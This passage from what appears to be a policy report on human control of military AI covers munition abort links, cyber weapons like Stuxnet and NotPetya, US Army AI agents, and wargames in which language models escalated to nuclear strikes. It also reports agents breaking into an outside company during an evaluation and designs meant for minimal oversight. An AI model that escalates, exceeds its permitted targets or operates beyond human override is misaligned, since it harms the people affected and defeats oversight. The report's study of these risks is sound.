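As a compromise between a continuous link and none, a munition could require a short "continue" message every ten minutes and abandon the attack if the message did not arrive. At the desert rate, the chance of a decisive change between messages would be 1.7 per cent, compared with 45 per cent over six hours without contact. The operator would need enough information to decide whether to send each message, perhaps from a separate reconnaissance drone, and an enemy could still defeat the munition by jamming. But brief messages are harder to block than constant video and reveal less about the operator's location.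 A timer alone does not give the operator these chances to stop the attack. The draft UN text nevertheless seems to treat timers and regular messages as alternatives, because it asks for deactivation "and/or" self-destruction.

### What each reading excludes

The principle has three plausible readings in these cases. On the strict reading, someone must be able to stop the system for as long as it can do harm. On the expiry reading, control may lapse only when so little time remains that a decisive change is unlikely. On the third reading, which is closest to the view of Australia and Germany, limits set before launch suffice if they make the effects predictable enough. The verdicts below are inferences, and each assumes that the principle applies to weapons.

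| Use without a working link | Strict reading | Expiry reading | Limits before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile or drone in its last half-minute | Excluded if it counts as AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anti-radar munition, six minutes over desert | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anti-radar munition, nine hours over desert | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed only if nobody can enter the area |
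| "Terminator mode" against people | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, because no preset limit protects a soldier who surrenders |
| Software left running all weekend | Excluded | Excluded if its errors could do real damage | Allowed only if its permitted actions are harmless or easy to reverse |

All three readings exclude "Terminator mode" as Kokhanovskyy describes it. Even a short flight would not change this, because soldiers can drop their weapons in a few seconds, and the drones were set to kill everyone they detected.

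The expiry reading fits the reasons for human control better than the strict one does. It explains why six hours without supervision is worse than thirty seconds, and it does not count against a pilot whose link drops just before impact. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate λ, most likely the commander who wants to launch. The strict reading requires no estimate, which is a considerable advantage in an institution under pressure, but it also rules out some attacks that are probably safe.

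The strict reading is much easier to accept for office software, because no enemy is hunting for the person monitoring it and the off switch can be a few metres away. An institution that leaves such a system unwatched over a weekend is usually trying to avoid paying for a night shift, which is a much weaker excuse than losing contact because of radio jamming.

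## Control over cyber operations and support systems

Unsupervised software can do serious harm without using force. Suppose a program that defends a military network mistakes a base hospital's records system for an intruder and disconnects it over a weekend. Doctors can no longer see patients' drug allergies, and the only person who could reverse the block is at home. The dignity argument hardly applies, because the program has not decided to kill anyone. But the patients face a danger that a supervisor could have removed in a minute, and someone should be accountable for that.

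The law of war may not cover similar harm to an enemy's civilians. According to Nayak and colleagues, the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack. If disabling it is not an attack, the legal duty to suspend an attack that goes wrong may not apply. The 2021 principle applies either way. Taddeo and colleagues want offensive cyber operations to respect distinction and proportionality, but they admit that proportionality is hard to judge when the damage is to data or services. A commander has some idea how many deaths would be too many to justify destroying a bridge, but much less idea how many days without banking would be too many.

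### Why networks make control harder

According to the US National Academies, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, while the opposite is usually true of a physical attack. An attacker who disables a foreign ministry's mail server may not know that the health ministry uses it too. The direct effects of a cyberattack can often be reversed quickly, which is an advantage over bombs, but restoring the server a day later does not help a patient who needed a test result before then.

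Programs that copy themselves create a further problem, because any delay in noticing a mistake becomes much more costly. Suppose a program starts on one computer and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. After *t* minutes there are

N = 2^(t/10)

copies. A supervisor who notices a mistake after half an hour has eight copies to deal with, but one who notices after three hours has 262,144. If a stop command then reaches 99 per cent of them, the remaining 2,621 will restore the original number in about 66 minutes. Real programs slow down as they run out of computers to infect, and these figures are invented, but they show why an off switch that nearly always works may be inadequate for software that spreads.

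*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene, and in places without communications. A cyber weapon inside an enemy network can do both, so much of the control has to come from decisions people make before they release it.

### A cyber operation stage by stage

Suppose a cyber unit wants to disable the computers that schedule an enemy's ammunition trains. It has to get into the network, reach the right machines, disrupt them and then end the operation.

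Getting access is usually slow, so people have time to deliberate. The unit can draw up a list of eligible targets, with enough technical detail to tell the railway's scheduling computers from similar ones elsewhere, and find out what else depends on those targets. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes a similar process for Britain's offensive cyber operations. Staff study the target network before and during an operation, and the operation's feasibility, benefits and risks are weighed at several stages of approval.

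Approval at this stage can go out of date long before the unit does any damage. Nayak and colleagues cite Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to some critical American systems for at least five years, and say that no operator reviews a set of targets continuously for that long. If the cyber unit waits even six months, the railway may have started using the same computers for hospital trains. Permission to enter a network should therefore expire, and disrupting it should require a new decision.

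While the program spreads, the unit can confine it to listed networks, limit the number of copies and set an expiry time. The expiry time is especially useful on a network with no outside connection, because it works without a signal from anyone. In the doubling example, an expiry time two hours after release would stop the spread at 4,096 copies. The two hours must run from the first release, because if each new copy starts its own clock, the program can keep spreading indefinitely.

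Before causing any disruption, the program can check that it has reached a listed machine and, if it has a communications link, wait for a person to approve the next step. The unit can also choose a reversible effect, such as locking the timetables and keeping the key, so that it can restore them if hospital trains turn out to depend on them. If the unit deletes the timetables, restoring them depends on the railway having good backups.

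To end the operation, the unit needs a tested way to stop the program. The test should use a realistic copy of the network, with some machines switched off or disconnected, and measure how many copies of the program fail to respond, since a handful may be enough to start the spread again. Even if every copy stops, the railway's engineers may have saved one, and they or anyone they share it with can analyze and reuse its code.

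Investigators can use logs to establish what the program did and whether it stayed within its limits. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for logging only if the operators record each action, keep the records and let a body outside the unit review them. This is difficult because records stored on the enemy's computers may expose the operation, and a program without a communications link cannot send them back to the operators.

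Outsiders have little evidence of how well any of these controls work. The National Cyber Force keeps most of its framework secret and generally does not acknowledge its operations. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection the force funded, MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) describe an almost complete lack of primary evidence about these operations. The contributors also disagree about how such controls affect Britain's effectiveness. Soesanto and Gajos suggest that Britain's commitment to responsibility may limit how effectively it can fight a war, while van der Walt and his co-authors think precision and accountability can make operations more effective.

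### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two well-known cyber weapons show how much depends on limiting the targets. Neither relied on modern AI.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the designers made Stuxnet able to spread by itself, including on USB drives. It also reached computers in Indonesia, India and the United States, but it did physical damage only at Natanz because it first checked for the plant's particular equipment. The designers had also set it to stop spreading in June 2012, but that was two years after its discovery, too late to prevent other people from obtaining the code.

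NotPetya spread in 2017 through Ukrainian tax software and destroyed data on the computers it infected. It had no built-in way to abort, and it spread beyond Ukraine because international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their worldwide networks. Nayak and colleagues estimate the damage at about $10 billion across 65 countries. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Britain calls "reckless", according to The Record.

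Nayak and colleagues score the cyber weapons Stuxnet and NotPetya equally low on override, at 0.29 out of 1. A weapon that nobody can abort should get 0 on their scale, so NotPetya's score looks too high. If people had almost no ability to stop either weapon, Stuxnet's narrow target was the main reason it did less damage than NotPetya. This is good evidence that limits set before launch can sometimes be enough.

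Stuxnet is weaker evidence for cyber weapons in general, because its designers had very detailed knowledge of an unusual target, and few other buildings contain the same machinery. They also released new versions of the weapon as they learned more. A unit that wants to disable a ministry's office laptops has a much harder task, because hospitals and schools use the same laptops.

WannaCry, another program that spread worldwide in 2017, raises a different problem because an outsider was able to trigger its kill switch. Nayak and colleagues call the switch an accidental leftover from debugging. A researcher activated it by registering a web address that the program checked, which spared many victims. A military that builds in a stop command therefore has to assume that the target will look for it and use it too. Restricting the command to authorised users would help, but it would also make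 the command more complicated and more likely to fail.

AI could weaken the kind of target limits that worked for Stuxnet. Engineers could eventually read Stuxnet's code and see which equipment it targeted. Taddeo and colleagues mention DeepLocker, a prototype IBM built in 2018, which used a neural network to select its target and stayed disguised until it reached that target. If a neural network encodes the conditions for an attack, a reviewer may be unable to read them and would then have to rely on tests.

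### AI agents since 2025

AI agents can also choose their own route through a network and decide what to do along the way. The evidence about military agents consists of officials' statements and procurement documents, mostly from the US Army, and nobody has published error rates.

The US Army has adopted AI agents for cyber operations faster than it planned. Its *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap under which semi-autonomous agents were expected by 2033. By August 2026, Army Cyber Command already had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's networks every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. US Cyber Command, the joint command for all the services, raised its request for one AI programme from $5 million to $138 million in a year, Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for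 top AI role*.

Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all agent work had a human in the loop. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a board decides which tasks the agents may later do unsupervised. Deciding task by task is sensible, since an agent that sorts alerts well may still be bad at judging which computers to disconnect.

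However, the Army's use of "in the loop" seems looser than the usual one, in which a person approves each action. Ceder writes that the agents check in with a human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could do six months of an analytics support officer's work in two days, or about three months of work between check-ins. A daily check may be fine for reports that nobody has acted on yet, but it would be nearly useless for an agent that can delete files.

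DefenseScoop reported that Eubank told a conference in August that when agents make mistakes, staff teach them the right way and the agents retrain. This probably improves the agents, but one that a supervisor learned to understand in August may behave differently in October. The board would have to reconsider its approvals after significant retraining, much as British rules require a new assessment after a material change.

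The Army's plans for offensive agents are harder to reconcile with the 2021 principle. In October 2026 it chose a bid for the ECHOTRIBBLE programme, whose agents would move through networks and neutralise targets. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quotes a public requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on networks with no outside connection. In one example from Army slides, the software lands on a laptop and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, but the Army had not yet awarded the contract in late October.

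*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents for bidders, obtained by Biddle, which state that the programme is mainly for offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. These options call for different levels of control, because a temporary shutdown gives people a chance to correct a mistake. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous".

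"Minimal" oversight could still meet the 2021 floor if one person understood the agents and could stop them in time, but nobody could stop them on a disconnected network. Expiry dates and strict target lists would reduce the danger, but an agent that picks its own methods is harder to confine than Stuxnet was. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company during an evaluation that July. A military that wants to keep agents within a target list should therefore enforce it with technical barriers rather than rely on instructions. Eubank's command has avoided the leading commercial models, so its agents may behave differently, but it has published no tests that would show this.

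### Defending a network at machine speed

The best argument for letting agents act alone is that some attacks are too fast for people to defend against. Nayak and colleagues observe that autonomous defences are often designed without a real-time override, because their value lies in their speed. Yet every government system they could find in public sources was a detection tool that left each action to an analyst. This may change, as according to DefenseScoop, the Army's principal cyber adviser told the same August conference that detection agents might respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

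People can supervise a fast agent if its actions are limited and easy to undo. For example, an agent might isolate up to 20 of its own side's computers before it needs a person's approval to isolate more. If it is wrong, 20 people lose an hour's work, and the supervisor has time to find out why. The agent should need approval before isolating any computer that runs a hospital or an air-traffic system. Eubank drew a related lesson from a wargame. He told reporters that his command had to determine "risk acceptance" for agents, according to Breaking Defense.

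Some defenders also break into an attacker's computers to delete data, which Taddeo and colleagues describe as part of active cyber defence. The agent should need human approval to do this, because attackers often work through hijacked machines. A fast counterattack could wipe the computers of a dentist who didn't know they had been hijacked.

### Logistics, intelligence and planning

Routine support work exposes far more people to AI than cyber operations do. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. Most of this use is probably harmless, but support systems can gradually weaken human control.

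Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it. Taddeo and colleagues warn that handing software testing to AI could leave personnel unable to test software themselves, and therefore unable to control the technology. The US Army's *Speed as a Weapon* describes a tool that searches through data so that analysts can go straight to assessing "an already-identified threat". This saves time, but analysts who no longer search will seldom discover what the tool has missed. An institution could have them search a sample of the data unaided each month and compare their results with the tool's, which would keep them in practice and test the tool.

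Security software can also put staff under surveillance. Taddeo and colleagues note that threat detectors may read files and emails, and that some identify users by how they move a mouse. Requiring human control creates pressure for more surveillance, because an institution has to record what supervisors do to know whether they check the machine's work. It can record how long they spent on a decision and what evidence they opened without keeping a biometric profile. If staff fear that every disagreement with the machine will count against them, the records will make control worse.

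Errors in support systems can spread into later decisions. Suppose an AI summary of an intelligence report leaves out the word "unconfirmed" before "weapons store". A planner copies the summary into a briefing, and another program adds the building to a map. An officer who sees it in both places may think that two sources agree. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a new command platform that combines more than 40 applications. Combining them makes such copying easier and makes the platform an attractive target for hackers. Showing the original source and its date beside every claim would let the officer see that both entries came from one report.

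### When light monitoring is enough

Light monitoring is enough when mistakes are minor and staff will notice and correct them before they do harm. Software that translates canteen menus needs little more than a way to report errors. The same software needs closer oversight when it translates intercepted phone calls, because a mistake could make a family gathering sound like a meeting of commanders.

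A system should count as part of the decision to use force if people rely on its output for something they must judge before attacking, such as what a building is, who is inside or whether an enemy attack has begun. Including every system that influences an attack would be too broad, since that would cover systems that forecast the weather or order fuel. Taddeo and colleagues give the example of a defence agency with only a few minutes to decide whether a missile launch is a threat. Software that combines the satellite data may formally be a support system, but if nobody has time to check its answer, it largely determines the decision.

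A support system can start to inform targeting decisions without any change to its software. For example, logistics staff may build a database of occupied buildings to plan deliveries, and a targeting team may later use it to decide which buildings are empty. The logistics staff may have checked it once a month, which was reasonable when the worst result of an error was a wasted trip. Before using it, the targeting team needs to find out how old each entry is and independently verify whether the buildings are occupied. The new use also calls for a new risk assessment.

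## Effects on national defence and international stability

An AI system can do serious damage without hurting any civilians. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might mistake a rival navy's frigate for an attacker during a stand-off and torpedo it. The frigate carries only sailors, but the attack could start a war between the two countries within hours. The 2021 principle covers this case because the assessment that sets the level of control must count harm to national defence and international stability.

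The list includes harm to a country's own defence partly because enemies look for weaknesses. Taddeo and colleagues warn that relying on AI could favour opponents unless someone monitors it and steps in promptly when it makes mistakes or degrades. An army that does not monitor its software may discover a flaw only when the enemy exploits it, so even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to accept the principle.

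They expect that as states use AI more aggressively in cyberspace, opponents will respond more fiercely, until the exchange leads to physical force. They also list arguments for and against autonomous weapons. These weapons might shorten wars or deter attacks, but they might also make wars easier to start and push weaker opponents towards terrorism.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes strategic stability as a situation where neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war happens only if somebody deliberately starts it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) use the history of the Cold War to distinguish two ways stability can break down: an arms race, in which each side's new weapons lead the other to build more, and a crisis in which the weapons give each side a reason to attack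 before it has reliable information. Altmann and Sauer, who belong to an association of scholars that campaigns for limits on military robots, think autonomous weapons will make both problems worse.

### How a loss of control can start or widen a war

The frigate's government sees only that the boat fired a torpedo. The boat's owners know it was a mistake, but they would say so even if it were not. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, lists this kind of misreading among three ways automated systems can escalate a conflict. If the boat had no communication link and kept no records, its owners may not know what happened, and their explanation will sound evasive. A supervisor might have prevented the shot, or could at least stop the other boats and help to explain what the first one did.

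Two automated systems can also escalate a fight between them even if each works as its owners intended. Suppose state A's defences answer any attack with *a* times the force they receive, and state B's answer with *b* times. If the first attack has force *F*, then after *n* full rounds the force is

F × (ab)^n

The fighting dies out if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. State A has cautiously set its system to respond with 20 per cent less force than it receives, so *a* is 0.8. If *b* is 1.2, then *ab* is 0.96 and the fighting slowly dies out. If *b* is 1.4, *ab* is 1.12, and after 20 rounds the force is nearly ten times that of the first attack. At ten seconds a round, this takes a little over three minutes.

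Real weapons run out of ammunition and do not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why it is not enough for a state to test its own system. State A can know *a* perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the fighting will grow, because state B keeps *b* secret. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* makes the same point about the systems of two adversaries, whose interaction nobody could test or foresee, and cites stock-market trading algorithms as a warning. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. An exchange helped to end the fall by pausing trade in a key contract for five seconds. No outside body can pause two armies in this way, so each side needs people who can pause its own weapons.

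Diplomacy in a crisis takes time. Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how faster conventional war could remove that time, even if AI is kept out of nuclear weapons systems. Leaders who fear losing within hours may decide to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or may give local commanders advance permission to launch. Either policy would make a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. A country that trusted its software completely might have no one in his position, or might have someone who had learned not to doubt the software.

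The article also describes a danger that human control does little to reduce. AI could combine data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, which countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that expects to lose these forces has a reason to use them early, even if an attentive human supervises every sensor.

Finally, uncrewed weapons make it easier for leaders to use force. The Forge calls this a moral hazard, because leaders take more risks when their own people are not in danger. Taddeo and colleagues add that autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, cannot object to an unjust war. However, the target of an attack may react more calmly if no one dies. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss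 of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore cause more incidents but make each one less serious. This helps only when the drones hit other machines, since an uncrewed boat that attacks a frigate can still kill the crew.

### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries because they cannot run controlled experiments on real crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

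Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 changed most, with its average escalation score rising from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. The models also built up their armed forces in every scenario, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario. The share was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training. Its output justifying one nuclear strike read "We have it! Let's use it."

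These results are weaker than they appear, because most of the increases between the first day and the last were not statistically significant and the researchers had given some nations conflicting goals. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and showed that escalation depends heavily on the settings. Removing almost all randomness from the model's output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

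Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the alarming behaviour is easy to change. But they tested only one model, its scores still rose during the game, and they did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. If a sentence in the instructions can make a model much calmer, a different sentence could presumably make it more aggressive, so a military would need to know who controls those instructions.

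Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

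Payne also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the attack looked deliberate to its opponent. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A country launched an all-out nuclear attack three times. Gemini chose to do so once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it to an all-out attack. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited". This is the closest any of the simulations comes to the patrol boat case, and it shows that a leader's restraint does little good if the system does not carry out the leader's decision.

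Deadlines also changed behaviour. When GPT-5.2 faced a deadline, the typical peak of its escalation rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere between a threat of strategic nuclear attack and a final warning. A test without time pressure could therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change.

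The rules also limit what the games can show. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so models that escalated were often playing well. Real leaders who won territory with nuclear weapons would still face the fallout, the deaths and the reaction of everyone else.

### Comparing models with people

A model's tendency to escalate matters less if people in the same position would escalate too. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players first recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president then uses the weapon, which misfires and causes casualties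 among the militia. The players must then plan what to do next.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models could not convincingly imitate different people, since filling a team with pacifists or with "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its actions.

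Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well the crew had been trained. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the human experts' recommendations, though with only 48 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, these facts should determine how much control a weapon needs, and the experts seem not to have used them much.

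*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with groups of MBA students in four exercises about real tensions, including those over Taiwan and Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. The students were not experts, so their choices are not a standard of good judgement. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, yet the models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. An official who read only the explanations could easily miss how severe the recommended actions had become.

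All of this is weak evidence about real governments. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and developers have already replaced the models in these studies with newer ones. Governments are much more likely to use language models as advisers. Their advice still matters if tired officials follow it, but none of the five studies put a human supervisor over a model to see whether the supervisor would reject bad advice. Researchers would learn more about human control from that experiment than from another tournament between models.

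### The case for loosening control

Critics of strict control can argue that it makes war more likely.

1. A state that looks easy to defeat invites attack.
2. In some kinds of fighting, the faster side usually wins.
3. Human control takes time and often needs a communication link, which the enemy can jam.
4. If a rival gives up human control, a state that keeps it will be slower and easier to disrupt.
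5. That state will then look easier to defeat, so its restraint may bring on the war it hoped to avoid.

Altmann and Sauer, who oppose autonomous weapons, also accept that a weapon without a link to its operator has a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled one, because it does not have to wait for a command. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events moved faster than human reactions. But he conceded that a rival might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

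The argument for loosening human control is most persuasive when a small country faces a large one. A defender with too few soldiers may need thousands of cheap drones that nobody has to steer, and these could prevent a war by deterring a neighbour from invading. Payne's games offer some support, because GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against other models after they came to predict that it would hold back. However, the rules rewarded escalation, so restraint was bound to do badly.

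Defenders of looser control can also argue that the danger is exaggerated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike anything that takes decisions about escalation out of leaders' hands. Greater uncertainty about AI could also make leaders more careful. If so, armed forces will keep control where it matters without being pressed to do so on ethical grounds.

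This last point supports the 2021 principle as much as it weakens it. If armies already have good reasons to keep control, a rule requiring it adds little burden. The earlier argument also assumes more delay than the principle requires. A ship's automatic missile defence, for example, can meet the principle's minimum standard.

Jamming is a harder problem, but engineers can reduce it. In Ukraine, pilots on both sides control some drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Some military disadvantage will remain, and a government that accepts the principle should plan for it, for example by buying more drones than it would otherwise need.

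The speed argument also applies much better to defence than to attack. A country deciding whether to start a war can usually take its time, and its neighbours fear weapons that make a sudden attack more likely to succeed.

### When each side gains by loosening control alone

The arms race that Altmann and Sauer expect can arise even if both governments would prefer to avoid it. The table gives invented payoffs for two states, with state A's first. Higher numbers are better.

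| | B keeps control | B loosens control |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A loosens control** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps control, A gets 8 by loosening its own control and 6 by keeping it. If B loosens control, A gets 3 by loosening its own and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by loosening control whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both loosen control and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by keeping it. Neither gains a military advantage, and the risk of accidental war is higher.

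These payoffs leave out the important risk that a system nobody can stop will shoot down its owner's aircraft, or draw its owner into a war as the patrol boat did. If this risk lowers the payoff of any state that loosens control by *c*, then loosening control alone is worth 8 − *c* instead of 8, and loosening it when the rival has done so is worth 3 − *c*.

| Cost to the user | If the rival keeps control | If the rival loosens control | Likely result |
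|---|---|---|---|
| *c* is below 2 | Loosen | Loosen | Both loosen |
| *c* is between 2 and 3 | Keep | Loosen | Depends on what each expects of the other |
| *c* is above 3 | Keep | Keep | Both keep |

When *c* is above 3, each state will keep control out of self-interest, without a treaty. When *c* is between 2 and 3, each state will keep control if it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance could be enough. When *c* is below 2, reassurance doesn't help, because each state would break a promise as soon as it could do so safely. Only inspections or punishment would change its choice.

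Inspections would be difficult because, as Altmann and Sauer observe, a change of software can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous weapon. A government could make that change after an inspection. The parts are also cheap and widely available, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for.

Governments also act on what they believe *c* to be. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later. Early on, a government may think that *c* is 1 when it is 4, and loosen control against its own interests. A rigorous risk assessment could correct this mistake, so the 2021 principle has some value even to a state that does not care about its neighbours.

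As systems become more reliable, *c* does fall, and the selfish reason for keeping human control weakens with it. Accidents would become rarer, but two reliable systems could still escalate a fight between them, as the example of the two defences shows.

The game is much simpler than real rivalry. Its two players each choose once between two options, while real governments can loosen control a little and see what happens. Rivals can also have different values of *c*. A government that doesn't mind losing its own soldiers to its own weapons has a low *c*, so it has no reason to be careful under the payoffs in the table.

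### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

The danger to the user is greatest with nuclear weapons, since a mistaken launch would probably destroy the country that made it. This helps explain why rivals have found it easier to agree about them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In December 2024, an American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such a decision.

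The statement by Biden and Xi was worth making, but it was a political promise with no inspections, and it covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning is like the analyst who approves a target from a faulty database, but with far more at stake. Software that detects missile launches is a particular worry because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, there have been hardly any nuclear attacks from which it could learn. Developers have to train it on simulations. The article suggests that the United States and China might also agree on human involvement in early warning, which the statement does not cover.

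A ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons would be easier to check, at least in part. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one in a 2021 report on AI and stability, along with a commitment to human control over launch. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory stay near an enemy's coast for years, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. A supervisor could not reliably communicate with such a weapon in deep water, so it would be very hard to reconcile with the 2021 floor.

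*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters most. A government that is sure its submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a person to check the warning, while one that fears losing everything in the first hour will be tempted to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass the authority to launch to others. On this view, leaving a rival's submarines alone may do more for human control than a joint statement would. The argument is sensible, but it will be unwelcome to navies that have spent decades learning to hunt submarines.

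### Hotlines and rules for autonomous vehicles

A hotline gives the patrol boat's owners a way to tell the frigate's government that the torpedo was a mistake. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The caller also needs a convincing explanation, which is hard to give if the boat kept no records. And a phone call is too slow when two systems are exchanging fire every ten seconds.

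Rules that prevent incidents are therefore more promising than calls made afterwards. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, because dangerous manoeuvres at sea had become common. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* supports the idea, partly because it could give states a forum to share information about the systems they deploy. The rules might set minimum distances, require vehicles to carry markings, or keep armed ones out of certain waters.

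Such rules restrict each side much less than a ban would, since both can keep their drones. Other countries can also see whether a boat stays five kilometres away, even though they cannot inspect its software. However, the 1972 agreement relied on captains who could signal to each other and use common sense when the rules did not fit. An autonomous boat might follow the distance rule and still ram a frigate that had lost its steering. Each vehicle would need a supervisor who could take over in such cases, so the agreement would work best between navies that already kept meaningful human control.

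Wider declarations have less effect. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, but it is not binding, and China and Russia did not join when the United States launched it in 2023. The UN treaty talks offer little on this subject because they concentrate on the law of war, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

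A navy can act without waiting for any of these agreements. It can fit its autonomous patrol boats with a recall command, keep records ashore and forbid the boats to fire first in peacetime. If one still torpedoes a frigate, the navy can order all the others back to port within minutes. The frigate's government can watch them leave, and it has more reason to believe what it sees than what it is told by telephone.

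## How states and treaty talks define the required control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each government decides whether its navy must fit patrol boats with a recall command. Governments have discussed common rules at the UN since 2014, and in November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to make any rules binding. Nearly all agree that people must keep some control over such weapons, or at least exercise judgement about their use. Their standards differ widely, and most require less than the 2021 principle does.

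### The American directive

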